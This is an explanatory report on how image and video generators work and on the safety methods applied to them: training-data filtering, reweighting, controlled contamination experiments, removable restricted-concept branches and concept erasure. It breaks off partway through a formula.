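# Safety fine-tuning of image and video generation models alongside base-model development

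## How image and video generators work and where safety can be added

An image or video generator is a neural network that produces a picture or clip from a written description (the prompt), and often from an uploaded image as well. OpenAI counts 4 billion images a week across its own services, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Developers write content policies that forbid material such as sexual, violent, hateful and deceptive content. Safety fine-tuning is one way to enforce such a policy. The developer takes the base model, which is the generator after its main training run but before any training for safety or for a product, and trains it further so that its outputs comply. This changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Developers can also act earlier, on the training data, or later, on users' requests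 and the generated images.

### From noise to an image

Most generators use diffusion, which *Veo*, Google's report on its video generator Veo 3, describes as the de facto standard for images, audio and video. Developers mix random noise into a huge collection of real pictures, at every level from faint grain to pure static, and train a network to estimate the noise. A network that does this well can make a new picture by starting from static and repeatedly estimating the noise and removing part of it.

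Doing this on raw pixels takes a great deal of computation, much of it spent on detail that viewers hardly notice. To reduce this, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder. It consists of an encoder network, which compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the picture from it. Diffusion then runs only on latents. With a compression factor of 8 per side, one of the settings they tested, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture becomes a grid of 128 by 128 positions, one sixty-fourth as many. Veo 3 also runs diffusion on latents, for video and sound together.

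The training objective is an average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent with noise added at level $t$, $\epsilon$ is that noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, and $c$ is the encoded prompt. The average is over training pictures, noise draws and noise levels. Nothing in the formula refers to what a picture shows, so a picture that breaks a content policy shapes the weights in the same way as any other picture. A base model therefore tends to learn whatever its data contain enough of.

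Newer models often use flow matching instead. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, studied a variant, rectified flow, in which a straight line joins the picture $x_0$ to the noise:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$. Suppose one number in a latent has $x_0 = 2$ and a noise value of −1. A quarter of the way along, at $t = 0.25$, the mixture is 1.25 and the velocity is −3. Going back that quarter gives 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, which recovers $x_0$. One step would be enough if the network predicted the velocity perfectly, but many images could have produced the same noisy latent, and the network's best first prediction is close to their average, which is blurry. Generators therefore take several smaller steps. When Black Forest Labs (2025) launched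 its FLUX.2 image models, it showed samples at 6, 20 and 50 steps. Users could get finer detail and more accurate lettering by waiting longer.

Esser and colleagues compared 61 formulations and found that rectified flow's straight line alone did not improve on ordinary noise prediction (an average rank of 5.67 against 2.88, where lower is better). Rectified flow ranked first, at 1.54, once they concentrated training on the intermediate noise levels, where the velocity is hardest to predict. They also showed that velocity training is equivalent to noise prediction with a different weight on each noise level. A safety method written for the noise-prediction loss should therefore have a counterpart for flow models, though it may not work equally well there.

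### The text encoder and guidance

A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the generator. Two common encoders are CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and the language model T5; *A-STAR* (2023) gives both as examples. After encoding the prompt, the system draws a random latent, denoises it over a set number of steps, and decodes the result. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, a mechanism called cross-attention lets each region of the latent use the words that concern it, so the word "cat" mostly affects the part of the picture where the cat is.

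Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network, whereas Esser and colleagues used pretrained encoders and kept them frozen. The two components can even run on different machines, and the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* includes code that runs the denoising network on a home graphics card while calling a text encoder elsewhere. Anyone can therefore change how a model responds to a word by modifying either the text encoder or the denoising network.

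Generators also need a way to control how strictly the picture follows the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, supplied the one now in wide use. During training they delete the prompt from a random share of the examples, so that a single network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the system computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference. In the notation of *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), slightly adapted:

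$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. Suppose the estimate for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A scale of 0 gives 0.2, so the prompt has no effect. A scale of 1 gives 0.5, the ordinary prompted estimate. A scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is further from the unprompted estimate than 0.5 is. *Generative Models* (2026) describes scales above 1 as an active shift away from the unguided model. A negative scale moves the picture away from what the prompt describes; a scale of −1, for example, gives −0.1. Ho and Salimans use a weight $w = s - 1$ instead, so a guidance value of 2 in one paper can be equivalent to 3 in another. They found that stronger guidance improves the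 quality of individual images but reduces variety across images.

### Generators inside a language model

A plain diffusion model returns an image for every prompt. Its final step decodes a latent into pixels, and it cannot output text. If a product built on such a model returns a refusal, the refusal comes from another component.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a different design. GPT-4o is autoregressive, so it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, and a single network handles text, audio and images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts this with the company's earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model. The addendum lists the chat model as the first line of defence, since that model can refuse a request in words before image generation starts. The two designs may overlap in practice. A sample image on OpenAI's launch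 page shows a whiteboard sketch that leads from tokens through a transformer and then a diffusion stage to pixels, though this only hints at the architecture.

Later systems, such as ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, also plan before they draw, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. Images 2.6, released in November 2026, lets developers set the amount of planning. Planning allows a safety measure that a bare diffusion model lacks. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn a harmful request into a harmless version and draw that instead, a behaviour known as safe completion.

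### From data to product

FLUX.2 is a useful example because its developer, Black Forest Labs, has described several stages of its development. The first stage is collecting data. According to the company's *Training Data Disclosure*, last revised in June 2026, the FLUX models were trained on privately acquired material, work from labelling services and paid contractors, usage data and synthetic data. Developers can add safety at this stage by removing harmful material before training. Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual material from the FLUX.2 data. It also removed known child sexual abuse material, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that works against online abuse.

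Base training follows, with a loss like those above. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, and can test them for unwanted abilities before the run ends. Fine-tuning then improves looks, editing and adherence to the prompt, and can also include safety training. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning that suppress certain concepts to guard against abuse through text prompts and uploaded images. Some developers leave the original weights fixed at this stage and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour.

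Many developers next distil the model, which means they train a faster version to reproduce in a few steps what the original does in dozens. The faster version learns from the original's outputs, so it should pick up the original's safety training along with its style, but developers can confirm this only by testing the faster version separately.

At release, the developer either runs the model as a service or publishes the weights. A service can include a safety stack of classifiers and monitors that check prompts, uploaded images and outputs. FLUX.2 [dev] has public weights that anyone can download, run and retrain, so these outside checks depend on whoever runs the copy. The downloaded weights do include the effects of what the developer did to the training data and the model itself.

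Developers use the terms for these stages differently. Black Forest Labs uses "post-training" for changes to the weights. Google lists watermarking and production filtering as post-training measures for Veo 3, but describes neither as changing what the model can render. Two developers who both report "post-training mitigations" may therefore have done different things.

### What the policies forbid

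OpenAI sorted the test prompts for its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, into sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, and violent and non-violent wrongdoing. A catch-all category includes compromising depictions of real people. The information in an image can also be harmful. A bioweapons expert examined test images from Images 2.0 and judged a few accurate enough to help a novice with a dangerous task.

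Google distinguishes deliberate misuse from harm that results from a harmless prompt. Deliberate misuse includes attempts to make disinformation, material for fraud, hateful content, sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Google's example of the second kind is a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and receives extreme gore, although many other videos would have met the request. Harmless prompts can also produce stereotypes. When Google had Veo 3 generate 16 videos for each of 140 professions, the people in them skewed towards lighter skin. Prompt filters can do little about such cases because the prompts contain nothing objectionable.

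A reviewer also cannot always judge an image by its pixels alone. OpenAI permits hateful symbols in a critical or educational setting and violence in fiction. In an example from Google, the words "image of a pig" and a video of a person from a marginalised group are each innocuous but insulting together.

### How developers and researchers measure success

The violative-output rate is the share of generated images or videos that break the policy. It depends heavily on the prompts and on the stage at which it is measured. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 22.0% before blocking. Testers ran 3,112 prompts they had designed to produce violations, and an automated grader found 685 violative images by consensus of ten judgements.

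A filter's recall is the share of violative outputs it catches. OpenAI's prompt and image checks together caught 658 of the 685 violative images, a recall of 96.1%, and missed 27, or 0.9% of all images. In thinking mode, recall was lower, at 87.5%, but the missed violations made up about the same share of all images, 0.8%, because the model produced far fewer violations to begin with (6.7% of images). Recall alone is therefore a poor guide to how much violative content users see.

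The over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the system blocks or refuses. For GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI reports the complement, the share of permitted requests that the system does not refuse. By subtraction, with only prompt and output blocking in place, the over-refusal rate was 5.9% on prompts derived from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system break its policy, and 0.4% on prompts that reflect real-world use. Rates measured on different prompt sets are not comparable.

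Two automatic scores track quality. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A pretrained image network converts every image into a list of features, and the score compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

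A lower FID is better. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt overall, and a higher score is better. CLIP converts the image and the prompt into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which some papers multiply by a constant. The two metrics can disagree about which model is better. Among the models that Esser and colleagues trained on ImageNet, one had a slightly higher CLIP score than another (0.256 versus 0.253) but a much worse FID (80.41 versus 44.39). Both metrics usually summarize a whole set of images, so damage to a handful of subjects may barely change them.

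### Where to intervene

Proponents of data filtering argue that a model can hardly render what it wasn't trained on. Concept erasure instead changes the trained weights until the model no longer renders a chosen concept. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of outputs, one safe and one that violates policy, to make it more likely to produce the safe one. Proponents of external checks would leave the generator unchanged and focus on a safety stack around it, which they can revise whenever the policy changes.

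## The case for filtering the training data

Developers who filter their training data argue that it is easier to teach a model missing material later, through fine-tuning, than to make a finished model forget what it has learned. OpenAI called the latter "much harder" when it explained in 2022 how it had prepared the data for its image generator DALL·E 2. By this reasoning, a developer should filter early and broadly, even if this removes many harmless pictures.

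OpenAI also warned that a model trained on explicit pictures might produce one in response to an innocent prompt. Black Forest Labs, in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), adds that limiting what a model sees in training can help stop users from combining lawful features into an unlawful image. Downloaded weights include the effects of filtering, but not checks that run outside the model.

### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

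OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. That was too many for people to review by hand, so it built image classifiers to filter out graphic violence and sexual content. For each category, staff wrote a specification and gathered a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't. They then improved the classifiers by active learning, using the current classifier to help choose which images people would label next.

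To reduce false alarms, OpenAI had people label images that the classifier had flagged. At this stage it set the classifier to catch nearly every harmful image, which also flagged so many harmless ones that they made up most of what people labelled. This could not reveal the harmful images that the classifier missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known harmful images they tended to get wrong. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label them.

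A classifier scores each image, and the developer discards images that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful images (higher recall) but also discards more harmless ones (lower precision). OpenAI favoured recall, in line with the argument about forgetting. Its filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded images did not violate the content policy.

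To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The version trained on the filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, but OpenAI did not report the size of the difference.

### Correcting the balance of men and women

For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered GLIDE model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost exclusively men, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%. It suggested two causes: the original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may be biased.

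OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. It illustrated the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Two-thirds of the remaining images show cats, so a model trained on them would draw too many cats. Doubling the training loss of every dog image restores the balance.

Real filters affect many subjects at once, and OpenAI did not want to list them by hand. It therefore trained another classifier on equal samples from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to estimate which of the two an image $x$ came from. The weight of an image is the ratio of the two probabilities:

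$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one left after filtering counts four times. In the example with pets, dogs are half of the unfiltered data and one third of the filtered data. The classifier should therefore give a dog picture a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6, and the weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a cat picture, the probability is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance. OpenAI noted that Choi and colleagues had used a similar approach in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), which also needs no labels for the unbalanced attributes.

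OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, using a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model, because a stronger one might learn exactly what the filter does. A strict filter makes every surviving image more common by the same factor, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight and leave the imbalance uncorrected. A weak classifier picks up only broad categories such as "dog", and the imbalance is between those categories.

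When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its behaviour on the biased examples moved much closer to the unfiltered model's. The changes in word frequency shrank to 1% and −1%, but OpenAI's post lists the two words in a different order here, so it is unclear which became more common. These figures describe the weighted captions rather than generated images, and OpenAI called them a proxy.

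OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, because its earlier models sometimes reproduced images that had many slightly different versions in the training data. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, yet human raters slightly preferred the model trained on the rest. Discarding data, at least when it is redundant, doesn't necessarily make a generator worse.

For its next model, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for particularly important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women, which the broad sexual filter had removed disproportionately. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nude or sexual images, and a few innocent prompts led to suggestive ones, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers,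 blocklists and refusals by ChatGPT. OpenAI could in theory have kept the strict filter and taught the model the missing material later, but it preferred to leave more of that material in from the start.

### Seven datasets and one generator

OpenAI compared only two models. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues ran a much larger controlled experiment for *No Safe Dose* (first published in May 2026), training the same generator from scratch on seven datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied some of the computing.

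The full dataset held 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a model that sorts images into safe and unsafe, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. Its nine unsafe categories include hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, self-harm, weapons and disasters. Friedrich and colleagues removed the flagged images to make a dataset with 0% unsafe images, and duplicated some of them to make datasets with 5% and 9.6%. They also drew random samples of 1 million and 100,000 images that kept the original 1.2%. The last dataset had 1 million images, including all 96,000 unsafe ones, so its unsafe share was also 9.6%.

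Every model had 1.2 billion parameters, the same frozen text encoder (T5-Gemma) and the same number of training steps. Each then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe content. The table gives the share that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe. The last column gives that share after a further round of training on safe images.

| Training data | Unsafe images in it | All prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts | All prompts, after fine-tuning |
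|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9M images, 0% unsafe | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 25.3% |
| 7.9M images, 1.2% unsafe | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 26.6% |
| 8.2M images, 5% unsafe | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| 8.6M images, 9.6% unsafe | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 32.2% |
| 1M images, 1.2% unsafe | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% | 29.3% |
| 100,000 images, 1.2% unsafe | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% | 33.1% |
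| 1M images, 9.6% unsafe | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 30.2% |

At full size, more unsafe training data led to more unsafe outputs, but with diminishing effect. The first 1.2% added about 4 percentage points, whereas the step from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarised this with a saturating curve:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

Here $p$ is the unsafe share of the training data and $q$ the unsafe share of the outputs, both in percent. At $p = 1.2$, the original dataset's level, the fraction equals one half, so that dataset produced half of the largest possible effect. A developer with a heavily contaminated dataset would gain little from removing half of the unsafe images and much more from removing the last percentage point. The curve is a rough guide because it fits four parameters to seven points. At the original contamination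 level it gives 21.9% unsafe outputs, compared with the 20.6% measured for the full-size model.

The headline figures also come from single training runs. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the 0% and 1.2% models with further random seeds and obtained averages of 17.7% and 21.8% over five models each, so the gap remained. But individual measurements of the 0% model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so differences of a point or two between single runs are weak evidence.

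The measured rate also depends on the classifier. When three other classifiers scored the same images, the clean model's rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. All four classifiers ranked the full-size datasets in much the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. The 16.6% figure also doesn't measure how often the model would break a commercial content policy, since OpenAI, for example, permits violence in fiction.

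### Proportion against number

The seven datasets make it possible to separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. Ordinary comparisons between models can't do this, because a larger dataset with the same unsafe share also contains more unsafe images. Two of the datasets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among 7.94 million pictures and the other among 1 million. The smaller set led to more unsafe outputs (26.2% against 20.6%). The sets of 7.94 million and 1 million with the same 1.2% unsafe share gave similar results (20.6% and 21.5%), although the larger had eight times as many unsafe images. The set of 100,000 did worse, at 23.5%, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety.

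The share of unsafe images in the training data might matter only because it determines how often such images come up during training. Every model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 images per step, or 25.6 million image presentations. Whatever the size of the dataset, about 310,000 of those presentations are of unsafe images at a share of 1.2%, and about 2.5 million at 9.6%. To test whether this frequency explains the effect, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images. This doubled the number of unsafe presentations, but the unsafe share of outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the unsafe share of the data without extending the training raised the unsafe share of outputs by 1.6 points. This suggests that the cause is the share itself rather than the number of unsafe presentations, though the longer run used a single seed.

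Removing a given fraction of the unsafe images worked as well on 8 million images as on 1 million. This has not been tested on the billions of images in some commercial datasets. A larger model, with 3.6 billion parameters, had rates of 16.3% and 19.7%, close to those of the smaller model.

### Which prompts and which subjects

The whole effect came from adversarial prompts. On safe prompts, about 1% of each model's images were classified as unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier noise. This is evidence against OpenAI's worry that users with innocent prompts would receive explicit pictures, but the test was not sensitive enough to rule it out. With 1,000 safe prompts per model, each rate rests on 5 to 15 images, so the test could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point. On a service that makes billions of images a week, even a tenth of a point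 would amount to millions of images.

Friedrich and colleagues credit filtering with removing about 35% of the risk on adversarial prompts. They compared the clean model (18.3%) with one trained on 5% unsafe data (28.2%), a share they created by duplicating images. Compared with the model trained on the original dataset (22.8%), filtering removed about a fifth of the risk.

The effect of unsafe training images varied considerably by subject. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original dataset but accounted for only 0.8 points of the rise in unsafe outputs, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Across the seven datasets, nudity and sexual content in the outputs followed the contamination level most closely, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship to it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body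 looks like, whereas whether a picture is hateful depends on context. They recommend strict filtering for content that must be learned from examples and other measures for content that depends on context.

Filtering did not measurably reduce quality. The clean model had an FID of 28.1 and a CLIPScore of 0.261, compared with 27.9 and 0.260 for the original. This is unsurprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the pictures.

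### What remains when the unsafe images are gone

The clean model's 16.6% is the most awkward result for advocates of filtering. LlavaGuard may have missed many unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter dataset that kept only pictures all four classifiers rated safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. To test whether the synthetic training pictures were to blame, they also trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered in the usual way, and the rate rose to 23.1%.

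The text encoder may also have contributed to the unsafe outputs, because it was trained on separate data that the filter didn't cover. In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining unsafe outputs to the encoder. To test its influence, they replaced the original encoder, T5-Gemma, with CLIP and with SafeCLIP, a variant of CLIP retrained to remove unsafe associations.

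| Text encoder | 0% unsafe data | 1.2% unsafe data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by 3 to 4 points with every encoder, and SafeCLIP lowered it whether or not the training data were clean. The fairest comparison is between CLIP and SafeCLIP, which share an architecture. On clean data, switching from CLIP to SafeCLIP reduced unsafe outputs by about a third. The switch had little effect on quality. FID went from 29.2 to 29.0, and CLIPScore fell from 0.258 to 0.252.

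In the revised version, Friedrich and colleagues no longer blame the encoder alone. They looked for a single direction in T5-Gemma's output that distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, and removed it. The rate did not fall (16.8% against 15.6% before, within the margin of error). They now suspect the denoising network, which may be able to assemble unsafe pictures from safe parts. They infer this by elimination, but an encoder can carry unsafe associations in more complicated ways than one direction, and the SafeCLIP result shows that the choice of encoder matters.

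Chance also strongly affects whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture. Friedrich and colleagues had the clean model generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. For 57% of the prompts none of the pictures was unsafe, for 40% some were, and for 2% all were. A single harmless picture is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce an unsafe one for the same prompt.

### Fine-tuning and the trend across released models

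Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned all seven models on a small collection of attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe. Unsafe outputs increased for every model. The clean model's share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest increase among the full-size models, and its advantage over the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

This complicates the argument from asymmetry, which holds that a developer can safely add harmless material later. Here, harmless material undid much of the filter's effect. Friedrich and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the extra training made the models more capable and realistic in general, so that the unsafe pictures they could already attempt became recognisable as unsafe. SafeCLIP's advantage shrank less. In a shorter fine-tuning run on clean-data models, the rate rose from 9.2% to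 18.6% with SafeCLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma.

Greater realism may also explain why newer models tend to produce a larger share of unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts on 17 generators with public weights, released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that this share rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat, which would fit developers filtering nudity but not other categories. The correlation with release date is moderate (0.58), and the models also differ in data, architecture and policy. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the trend does not necessarily mean developers have become less careful.

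The experiment has other limits, most of which Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. They used one family of architectures and did not test later training with reinforcement learning. They relied on automated classifiers to identify unsafe content, and they neither trained nor tested on illegal material, so the results do not show whether any model produces it. The experiment is still the best available evidence that filtering works but is not enough on its own.

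### Combining concepts learned separately

A generator can draw things that never appeared in its training data. Its training pictures contain far more combinations of objects, colours, materials and settings than a network could store individually, so the network reaches a lower loss by learning features that many pictures share, such as the sheen of bronze or the shape of a chair, and linking each feature to the words that describe it. A prompt can then activate several features together, including in combinations absent from the data, because the training objective does not rule these out. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives the example of an avocado chair, which a model can draw because it has learned about avocados and about chairs.

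*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) provides more recent evidence from experiments on coloured digits and photographs of faces. Certain combinations of attributes were withheld from training but could still be recovered from the trained model. The tests covered only new mixtures of known elements, so they do not show that a model can produce an element it never learned.

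This would explain why filtering reduces nudity more than hateful content. Nudity is itself an element, and a filter can remove most examples of it. A humiliating scene may consist entirely of ordinary people, objects and gestures, and no developer could remove all of those. Filtering doesn't fully prevent nudity either. Stable Diffusion 2.x could still produce explicit pictures even though its developers had filtered such pictures out of the training data.

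The problem is most serious for child sexual abuse material. Child-safety organisations recommend that developers remove known abuse images and also keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow such recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) examined whether removing pictures of children from the training data would work. They concluded that current detection methods cannot find every picture of a child in a large dataset, and that this kind of filtering gives limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers and none for models with public weights.

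The filter also affected harmless subjects. Models trained without images of children had more difficulty with related subjects such as playgrounds, and they drew mothers as noticeably older women, as Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. A filter removes everything else in the images it rejects, which is also how filtering reduced the number of women in OpenAI's data.

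A broader filter can succeed, but it may produce a model that few customers would want. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers removed all people from its training data and then could not get it to draw a person. They add that a developer who filters must decide which concepts to remove, how to define and detect them, and which parts of the generator to train from scratch. The last decision is easy to overlook because most developers reuse a pretrained text encoder.

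### A removable branch for restricted concepts

Filters discard whole pictures, though often only part of a picture is objectionable. A photograph of a firearm also contains information about shadows, materials and camera angles. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes training on all the data and confining what the network learns about restricted concepts to a part of the network that the developer can remove.

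Their design changes the attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. Each layer has a safe, an unsafe and a shared branch, with separate weights. Before training, a language model splits every caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to the shared branch. Captions of harmless pictures go to the safe and shared branches in the same way. The layer then adds the two results to its current representation of the picture, $x$:

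$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{mode}}$$

The term $\Delta x_{\text{mode}}$ comes from the safe branch or the unsafe branch, depending on the picture. The shared branch contributes for every picture but never receives the word "rifle", so training does little to make it link that word to an image. After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch.

Rajan and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They declared 0 to 4 safe and 5 to 9 unsafe, and included thick strokes only among the unsafe digits. The shared branch received captions such as "a thick digit", while one of the other branches received the digit's identity. With the unsafe branch removed after training, the model drew thick versions of 0 to 4, which had never appeared in the data, and did not draw 5 to 9. The method is useful because the model can combine separate concepts, the same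 ability that weakens an ordinary filter.

They then used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They treated 131 classes, nearly all of them dogs and their relatives, as safe and the other 869 as restricted. They used an image classifier to check whether each generated picture showed the requested class. They also trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned web images, with 11 restricted categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters, dogs and denim. The table compares their model with one trained on all the data and one trained only on safe data.

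| Model | ImageNet: safe classes drawn correctly | ImageNet: restricted classes drawn | ImageNet: FID | CC12M: restricted requests fulfilled | CC12M: prompt-following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 83% | 56% | 6.68 | 56.4% | 84.2 |
| Safe data only | 79% | 0% | 8.23 | 5.9% | 79.3 |
| Pristine | 91% | 0% | 7.32 | 13.3% | 82.3 |

On ImageNet, the Pristine model suppressed restricted classes just as well as the safe-only model and produced better pictures. When Rajan and colleagues switched the unsafe branch back on in place of the safe one, the model drew restricted classes 62% of the time and no longer drew the safe ones. The restricted knowledge was therefore largely in the unsafe branch, and a developer who publishes the weights would have to leave that branch out.

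Dogs are an easy case because they look alike and differ from most other classes. When the safe set was 150 randomly chosen classes, the Pristine model drew only 39% of them correctly, compared with 57% for the model trained on everything and 25% for the safe-only model.

The results on CC12M are more mixed. The Pristine model recovered about three-fifths of the loss in prompt following, but it fulfilled restricted requests more than twice as often as the safe-only model (13.3% against 5.9%). A developer who mainly wants to prevent such images would still do better to remove the data. The drawback of removing it is also clearer here than in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, because the restricted categories covered 38% of CC12M rather than 1.2%.

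Rajan and colleagues ran another test relevant to the claim that forgetting is hard. They took the ImageNet model trained on all the data, added the three branches and retrained it on the full dataset. The classifier no longer recognised any restricted classes in its pictures, but the model drew safe classes correctly less often than the original Pristine model (86% against 91%). Its pictures for restricted prompts also resembled real photographs of those classes more closely, covering 54% of their variety, against 22% for the model that had the branches from the start. Late removal was possible but less thorough, and it required the developer to train on the entire dataset again.

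The method only works for concepts that the developer lists before training starts, because they have to label every picture that contains one and split its caption. If the developer adds a concept to the policy after training, that concept is already spread across the shared weights, and they need a method that works on a finished model, such as concept erasure.

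## The case for removing concepts from a trained model

Developers can only filter data before training, and training again is expensive. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures and counted the images with exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417. The paper's method, which trains a copy of version 1.4 for another 1,000 short steps, reduced the count to 134.

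Some harms are also discovered only after training. Users of Stable Diffusion found that they could imitate living artists by putting an artist's name in the prompt, and several artists sued. By then, filtering the training data would have meant training the model again.

Another argument for removing concepts applies to models with public weights. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter that withheld sexual images, but users had the code and could disable it. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that erasing a concept from the weights makes the weights safe to distribute, but later work disputes this.

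### Steering away from a concept during generation

The best-known erasure method grew out of one that changes no weights at all. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third noise estimate to the two that ordinary guidance compares. Their system makes it for a text $c_S$ that lists twenty kinds of unwanted content, from hate and nudity to theft. It then subtracts part of that text's influence:

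$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \gamma\right]$$

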